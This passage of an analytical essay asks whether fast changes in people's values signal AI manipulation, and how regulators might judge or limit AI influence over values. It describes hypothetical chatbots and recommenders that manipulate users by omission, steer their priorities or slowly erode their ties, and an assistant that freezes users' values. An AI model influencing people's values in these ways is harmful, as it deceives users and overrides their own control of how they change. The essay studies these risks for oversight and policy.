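Speed can still be evidence of manipulation. Someone who changes their mind within an hour has had little time to check what they heard or talk to anyone who disagrees. When a society changes slowly, people can see how a new value works out for those who adopt it first, as daughters do in Fernández's model of working wives. They can also abandon the value before they have rearranged their families and laws around it.

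The argument about private reflection applies to individuals, but points per year measure a population. If 3 in 100 people change their minds each year, each of them may have thought about it for a decade, while a much slower national trend could consist entirely of people who changed their minds overnight. The speed of national change is therefore better evidence of how much time there was for public debate than of how carefully anyone reflected.

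A quick decision is also more suspicious when someone else hurried it. The man whose friend came out could have taken a year to think, whereas a salesperson who says that an offer ends at midnight is trying to take away the buyer's time to think.

How much suspicion a fast shift deserves depends on how often fast shifts happen innocently. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

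odds of manipulation after seeing a fast shift = odds before × (share of manipulative shifts that are fast ÷ share of innocent shifts that are fast)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 shifts in the values of different groups of chatbot users, and manipulation caused 100 of them. If 60 percent of the manipulative shifts and 10 percent of the other 900 are fast, then 60 of the fast shifts are manipulative and 90 are innocent. Learning that a shift was fast therefore raises the probability that it was manipulative from 10 percent to 40 percent (60 out of 150). That might justify an investigation, but most of the fast shifts are still innocent.

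The next table changes only the share of innocent shifts that are fast.

| Innocent shifts that are fast | Fast innocent shifts | Fast manipulative shifts | Probability that a fast shift is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 18 | 60 | 77 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 | 60 | 40 percent |
| 30 percent | 270 | 60 | 18 percent |
| 60 percent | 540 | 60 | 10 percent |

In the last row, speed is no evidence at all, because innocent shifts are fast just as often as manipulative ones.

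A slow pace doesn't rule out manipulation either. In the original example, 40 of the 850 slow shifts are manipulative, or about 5 percent. A regulator who investigated only fast shifts would miss all 40. If manipulators slowed down until only 10 percent of their shifts were fast, the same share as among other shifts, speed would stop being evidence of manipulation here too.

Nobody has measured these shares for AI. Historical records suggest that fast innocent shifts are rare over a decade, but that apparent changes of several points within a year are common. A fast national shift that lasts ten years is therefore better evidence of an unusual cause than one that lasts a year, though that cause may not be manipulation.

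Rapid value change may be much more common in individuals than in countries. Ashton and Franklin note that a chronic illness can change even people's meta-preferences, which are usually more stable than their ordinary preferences. A rapid change in one person is therefore probably weaker evidence of manipulation than a rapid change in a country.

### Who controls the change?

In essays on the value change problem, Nora Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change by how it came about, separately from whether the new value is good. Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel directs his own change and can slow, stop or redirect it, while the cult leaves Elsa much less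 able to do so.

A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a few weeks of watching videos that a recommender system chose. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company's financial interests shaped the recommendations, but the system interfered with Finley's self-control far less than the cult did with Elsa's. Daniel and Finley changed at about the same speed, yet Ammann judges their cases differently. In this account, it matters whether people can slow a change down, however fast it happens.

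One objection is that some worthwhile changes, like a walk across a hanging bridge, can't safely stop halfway. Ammann sees the appeal of this objection but would still insist on a legitimate process, even if that means losing some good outcomes. For example, the account would generally rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful. Ammann calls the account a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, which are hard cases because children have little control over their upbringing, yet few people would call all of it illegitimate.

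Franklin and colleagues would also consult people's preferences about how their preferences change. A woman might be happy for a documentary to change her view of prisons, but object if an advertisement did. These preferences could also cover speed. A smoker may want to lose the desire for cigarettes by Monday, while someone questioning their religion may want to take years, so applying one speed limit to both would ignore what they want.

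Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommender systems learn what people want by telling users which preferences the systems have inferred. A user who has watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether they recognize that taste as their own. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man who vaguely feels he ought to like opera may not want an app to spend a year training him to enjoy it.

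### Checks other than speed

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about an AI system's influence:

- Did people know that the system was trying to influence them, and why?
- Did it give them true and relevant reasons?
- Could they slow the change, stop it or leave?
- Do they endorse the change later, knowing how it happened?
- Who gained from it?

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that systems with more power over people's preferences meet stricter requirements, including disclosure, reversibility and ways to contest the influence. An unusually fast shift in values could be a reason to apply such requirements, but not proof of wrongdoing.

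Disclosure matters most when it would weaken the influence. Benn and Lazar give the example of an advertiser who promotes one product to different people in different, perhaps conflicting, ways. A customer who knew this might resist the advertising. But telling people about an influence may not protect them from it. Teng and colleagues make this point about warnings that a writing assistant is biased.

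A chatbot that gives only true reasons can still manipulate people by leaving things out, and a fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately would not notice the omission.

Knowing who gains from a value change can reveal a motive, but it can't settle whether the change was manipulation. Benn and Lazar point out that companies usually try to both benefit users and make a profit. Many philosophers also think that manipulating people for their own good can still wrong them.

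### Can later approval justify an influence?

Kanwal and Tran include later endorsement among their constraints on AI systems. They compare what happened with changes to it that were readily available, and judge the result by the person's preferences at the end:

dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by final preferences ≤ permitted level

The cult's influence on Elsa could easily pass this test. If the cult has taught her to love jazz and to be grateful for its methods, she will approve of what it did. More effective influence is more likely to pass, because it has more control over the preferences used to judge it. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone, because they also limit how far preferences may move.

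Using people's original preferences has the opposite problem. Daniel was so bored at his first jazz concert that he fell asleep, and by his standards then, weeks of listening would have been a waste of time. Always judging by earlier preferences would count against much of what people learn to appreciate.

One partial solution is to ask people what they think of the change after they have taken a break from the system and learned how it influenced them. Companies could test this with an experiment. Suppose a chatbot has led 200 users to care more about their careers and less about their families, and researchers explain its methods to a randomly chosen half. If 90 percent of the uninformed users approve of the change but only 50 percent of the informed ones do, much of the approval depended on users not knowing how the chatbot had influenced them.

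It would still not solve the problem of Elsa, who may know exactly what the cult did and admire it. Later approval of an influence is therefore much weaker evidence in its favour, while later rejection is strong evidence against it. Researchers could also ask people, before they use an AI system, which methods of persuasion they would accept. The system can't have shaped those answers, although other influences may have.

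### Legal and working definitions

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that several conditions must all be met, including significant harm.

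According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to deceive, so a company can't defend itself merely by showing that its system learned manipulative tactics on its own. The guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how the system works. Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that other EU laws already restrict manipulation that uses personal data or takes place on online platforms.

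The Act sets no speed above which influence becomes manipulation. It also deals poorly with gradual changes in values, because a violation requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. A companion chatbot could make its users care less about their friends over several years without causing any single decision or injury that a regulator could identify.

Non-legal definitions of manipulation also leave out speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, has a category for AI that changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values", including by giving confident moral verdicts that the user adopts uncritically. This definition addresses values directly, but applying it requires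 deciding which of a person's values are authentic. After years of influence, that may be as hard as interpreting Elsa's approval.

Scale matters more than speed. Article 5 covers distorting the behaviour of a group as well as of one person, though it sets no minimum number of people. Benn and Lazar describe "stochastic manipulation", which has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but can change the behaviour of a large group. Swaying a fraction of a percent of voters can decide a close election. Benn and Lazar think each individual suffers only a minor wrong in such cases, and that the greater danger is the power a few people gain over everyone else.

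## Is the past a standard worth holding AI to?

A regulator who investigates AI only when values change faster than they did in the past assumes that the past speeds were acceptable. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people would have accepted those speeds if they had seen the changes coming. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people who fear AI systems with strange values mostly fear something that any distant future would bring.

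### Change that nobody controlled

Hanson assumes that human beings can take on very different cultures, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly track technology and the economy, and that technology and the economy will probably change more than 50 times as fast within the next century or so. If all three assumptions are right, our descendants will soon hold values that seem foreign to us, with or without AI.

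A 50-fold increase would make the historical figures useless as a guide to what is normal. American approval of working wives took 89 years to rise by 70 points, and at 50 times that speed it would have taken less than two years. But the forecast depends on a link between economic growth and value change, and that link is weak in the periods with good records. A country's income did not predict how fast its birth rate fell, and approval of working wives rose more slowly after 1972 even though the American economy kept growing.

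It is easier to show that nobody controlled how values changed in the past. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson says that during his lifetime parents have come to give children far more attention, while religion and patriotism have declined. He notes that Americans won't even switch to metric units, yet they let their values change without anyone choosing the changes in advance or evaluating them afterwards.

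Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody chose for farming to replace hunting and gathering, or for slavery and stricter social hierarchies to spread. He writes that where competition is strong or customs drift at random, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, also covers how farming produced a world that few people would have chosen.

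Garfinkel therefore thinks "losing control of our future" is a poor description of what could go wrong with AI, and suggests three more precise worries. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. Any of these could happen slowly, so limiting the speed of change would not prevent them. Garfinkel also thinks the results of AI could be much worse by our values than the results of farming were by hunter-gatherers' values.

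Some of Hanson's critics reply that AI might change values faster than human culture would. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, answers that human culture should also change quickly, and doubts that clock time matters compared with how many events people live through. But calendar time does matter for humans, because a child takes about 18 years to grow up however eventful those years are, and only about 2 percent of adults are new each year. Points per year is so a reasonable unit for changes in human values, even if it would be a poor one for AI systems' values.

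### Has recent change done harm?

Hanson argues separately, in *Our Big Oops*, that modern cultures have been drifting in a harmful direction, and he compares humanity to a driver whose steering is too slow for the road. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures whose surroundings changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed those with customs that worked badly, and neighbours replaced them. Since then, most of these cultures have merged, the economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and peace and prosperity have allowed customs to survive whether or not they work.

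His main example is fertility. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop, while small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, grow to dominate the world.

Hanson calls customs maladaptive when they make a group less likely to last, which is different from making its members worse off. The fall in child deaths weakened the selection of cultures, and few parents would want it reversed. He answers that a culture that dies out can't achieve its other goals either. That argument is serious for birth rates far below replacement but weaker for, say, the acceptance of same-sex marriage. He also suspects that drift has increased mental illness and drug addiction, but he doesn't compare countries that changed quickly with those that changed slowly.

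*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that market competition could shape the cultures of AI systems and so end cultural drift. Laws that forced AI to follow human culture would prevent this. One reader objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to become more adaptive would be to leave humans out.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the opposite conclusion from the same premises. If ordinary drift in values would eventually produce a future without value, people who care about the future have a reason to control that drift as well as AI. They could still leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection, rather than fixing today's values forever. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about steering the values of future people, and thinks the debate about AI should take that unease seriously.

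Applying Carlsmith's reply to the yardstick would make it stricter. If values have been changing too fast for a century, the speed of the fastest decade on record is too high a limit, and a better one might apply to television or political campaigns as well as AI. Hanson's history shows that past speeds may not have been safe, but it gives no reason to think higher speeds would be safer.

### Coercion, hardship and commerce

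Many of the fastest changes had causes that nobody would use to justify them. Official pressure helped lower births in China, and hardship may have done so in Iran. English factory owners taught punctuality with fines. We can learn little from the speed of such changes about what people would have agreed to.

In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson tried to rank 16 possible causes of modern value change using informal polls. Respondents put the loss of religious belief first, with a score of 100, and growing confidence in reason second, with 85. The idea that traditional values caused suffering scored only 25, and the idea that they no longer made people happy scored 16. Six language models gave very different rankings. Polls of this kind also record opinions about history rather than its actual causes.

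One response is to leave coerced changes out of the standard. This would greatly change the standard for birth rates, because it would exclude China's fall, which was among the fastest on record. It would change the limits in points per year very little, because American support for same-sex marriage, one of the fastest changes, grew without any government forcing people to change their answers.

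### A standard that moves

The limit also depends on when someone sets it. In 1945, a regulator using Gallup's question on working wives would have set it at 0.2 points per year at most, because approval had risen no faster than that since 1936. Over the next 24 years, approval rose by about 1.5 points per year, more than seven times that limit. A regulator today could cite Greece to justify a limit of 2.8 points per year.

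Part of this increase is real. Birth rates, for example, have fallen faster in countries where the decline began later. But the highest speed on record also rises because pollsters now ask more questions in more countries. Gallup polled one country in 1936 and now polls more than 160. The fastest decade of change found among 160 countries will usually be faster than the fastest found in one, even if values are changing no faster than before.

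AI could push the limit up further. Suppose a regulator resets it every ten years to the fastest speed yet recorded, AI always uses its full allowance, and other causes add 0.8 points per year in the same direction. Then:

next limit = current limit + 0.8

The limit would rise from 2.8 to 6 points per year after four resets, even though only AI had sped up. Using only data from before chatbots were widely used would prevent this, but the regulator would still have to choose between the speeds of 1945, 1970 and 2020.

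### Judges shaped by the change

Most Americans would probably call the growth in support for same-sex marriage an improvement, but about two-thirds of them now support it, so they are judging the change by the value it produced. Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad that the process that shaped them wasn't pushed towards different values. Even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from wanting that.

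Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the earlier people would approve on reflection. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. On one traditional view, a good enough argument would have persuaded him it was wrong, so preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson denies that reason had much to do with such changes, which suggests that the ancient Greeks might have found our values horrifying however long they reflected. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates their horror, but we can't check by asking them.

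People who have changed their minds are the nearest substitute. Many older Americans, for example, once rejected gay and lesbian relations and now accept them. They can describe what persuaded them, but they too would judge the change by their present values.

### What have societies absorbed?

A defender of the yardstick doesn't have to claim that past change was good. Historical speeds show what pace of change families, schools and governments have coped with so far. Faster change might be harmless, but nobody has experience of it. That is a reason to look closely at faster change caused by AI, though it does not make slower change acceptable.

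This defence needs evidence that societies coped, and some of the evidence is discouraging. At China's recent birth rates, each generation will be about half the size of its parents'. People born before the steep fall of the 1970s are only now retiring, so one of its harmful effects is appearing half a century later. A slow decline to the same low birth rate might have caused the same problem, but pension systems would have had longer to adjust.

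Fast changes in attitudes have not always lasted either. Republicans' support for same-sex marriage has dropped steeply since 2022. Wheaton found that a backlash among men after the Equal Rights Amendments persisted for decades, although laws provoked it and the speed of change may have played no part.

None of this isolates the effect of speed, which would require comparing societies that went through similar changes at different speeds. Britain and Denmark would be a good pair, because their birth rates fell by similar amounts but much faster in Britain. If speed itself does harm, British families or institutions should have suffered more, after allowing for other differences between the countries.

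The defence is weakest for the highest speeds because the fastest changes in opinion are also among the most recent. The fastest measured decade of religious decline in Greece ended in 2023, too recently for anyone to know its long-term effects. Any harm from slower changes in the mid-twentieth century has had far longer to appear. A limit based on what societies have demonstrably absorbed should therefore be well below 2.8 points per year.

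### When AI holds values back

An AI system could also do harm by keeping values from changing. An assistant that remembers its user may go on giving advice that suits the person they were last year. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this possibility with a mathematical model of people who all have personal assistants. For a single user, leaving out the influence of other people, the model reduces to two equations:

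change in *V* = *α* × (*M* − *V*) + *w* × (*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ* × (*V* − *M*)

Here *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that would best suit current conditions. The assistant pulls the user towards its picture with strength *α*, while experience pulls the user towards *E* with strength *w*. The assistant updates its picture at rate *λ*. If conditions change at a steady speed, the user ends up trailing behind them by:

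lag = speed of *E* × (*α* + *λ*) ÷ (*λ* × *w*)

The formula gives a lag equal to 40 time steps of change at the default settings of 0.1 for *α* and *λ* and 0.05 for *w*. The lag would be 20 time steps of change without the assistant's pull and 120 with a pull five times as strong. In simulations, populations under a stronger pull also took longer to recover from a sudden change in conditions.

Once the lag is constant, however, the user's values change as fast as conditions do. A survey that measured only speed would show nothing unusual, even though everyone's values were permanently behind conditions. But if institutions follow what people value, the speed itself stays lower, because people whose values change more slowly also slow the institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond as quickly as people learn, the default pull cuts the pace of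 change from a half to a third of what outside forces alone would produce.

The paper also draws on philosophers who object to freezing people's preferences. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform what a person values, and an assistant that keeps people as they are may steer them away from such experiences. Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice gives weight to a person's past, present and future selves, but an assistant that learns only from the past gives the future selves none.

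Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that reduce their influence on users whose values no longer suit current conditions. But such an assistant would need to know which values suit the times, and whoever decided that would gain considerable influence. Under the model, a person who resists a society's turn towards cruelty also counts as badly adapted, though the researchers acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity. They have no data from real users.

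### Feedback between models and users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) look for such an effect in real conversations. They suggest that language models learn beliefs from people and repeat them to users, who take the repetition as independent confirmation. Companies then train new models on what those users write, and each new model repeats the beliefs with more confidence.

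In their mathematical version, one AI and its users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The group settles on a false answer if:

number of users × AI's trust in users × users' trust in AI > 1

With 100 users, this happens once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable. The result assumes that users never talk to each other and don't notice that the AI is repeating their own views. It also concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies to values only by analogy.

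Qiu and colleagues then had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. The authority took its views from the group. On every topic, opinions gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average started near the middle, rose to about 0.9, and stayed there. A test for fast change would have flagged the early shift in that simulation but not the period after opinion stopped moving.

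The evidence from real users is weaker. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new model version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after new versions, but chance could explain four of those results.

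People's questions to a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they believe, since a new version may attract different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

### A lower limit on speed

If AI can slow or prevent changes in values, a limit on the speed of change might need a minimum as well as a maximum. But a fixed minimum for every value, such as 0.3 points per year, would make no sense. American attitudes to abortion rights stayed stable for decades, and nobody should have to change their views to meet a minimum rate.

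A sensible minimum rate of value change would compare change with AI to change without it. Suppose approval of fathers who stay at home with their children would rise by 1.5 points per year without AI, but rises by only 0.5 with it. AI is then slowing the rise by 1 point per year. That exceeds a limit of 0.8 points per year on AI's influence, even though opinion is changing more slowly overall. A limit on how fast AI moves opinion away from where it would otherwise be, in either direction, therefore already includes a minimum.

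Such a limit would detect the lag in Tomašev and colleagues' model only while the lag was growing. Detecting it afterwards would require a second limit, on the size of the lag, like the ceiling that Kanwal and Tran propose. Both limits require a good estimate of what would have happened without AI, because values can stall for other reasons. For example, the pause in America's religious decline began around 2020, before most people had used a chatbot.
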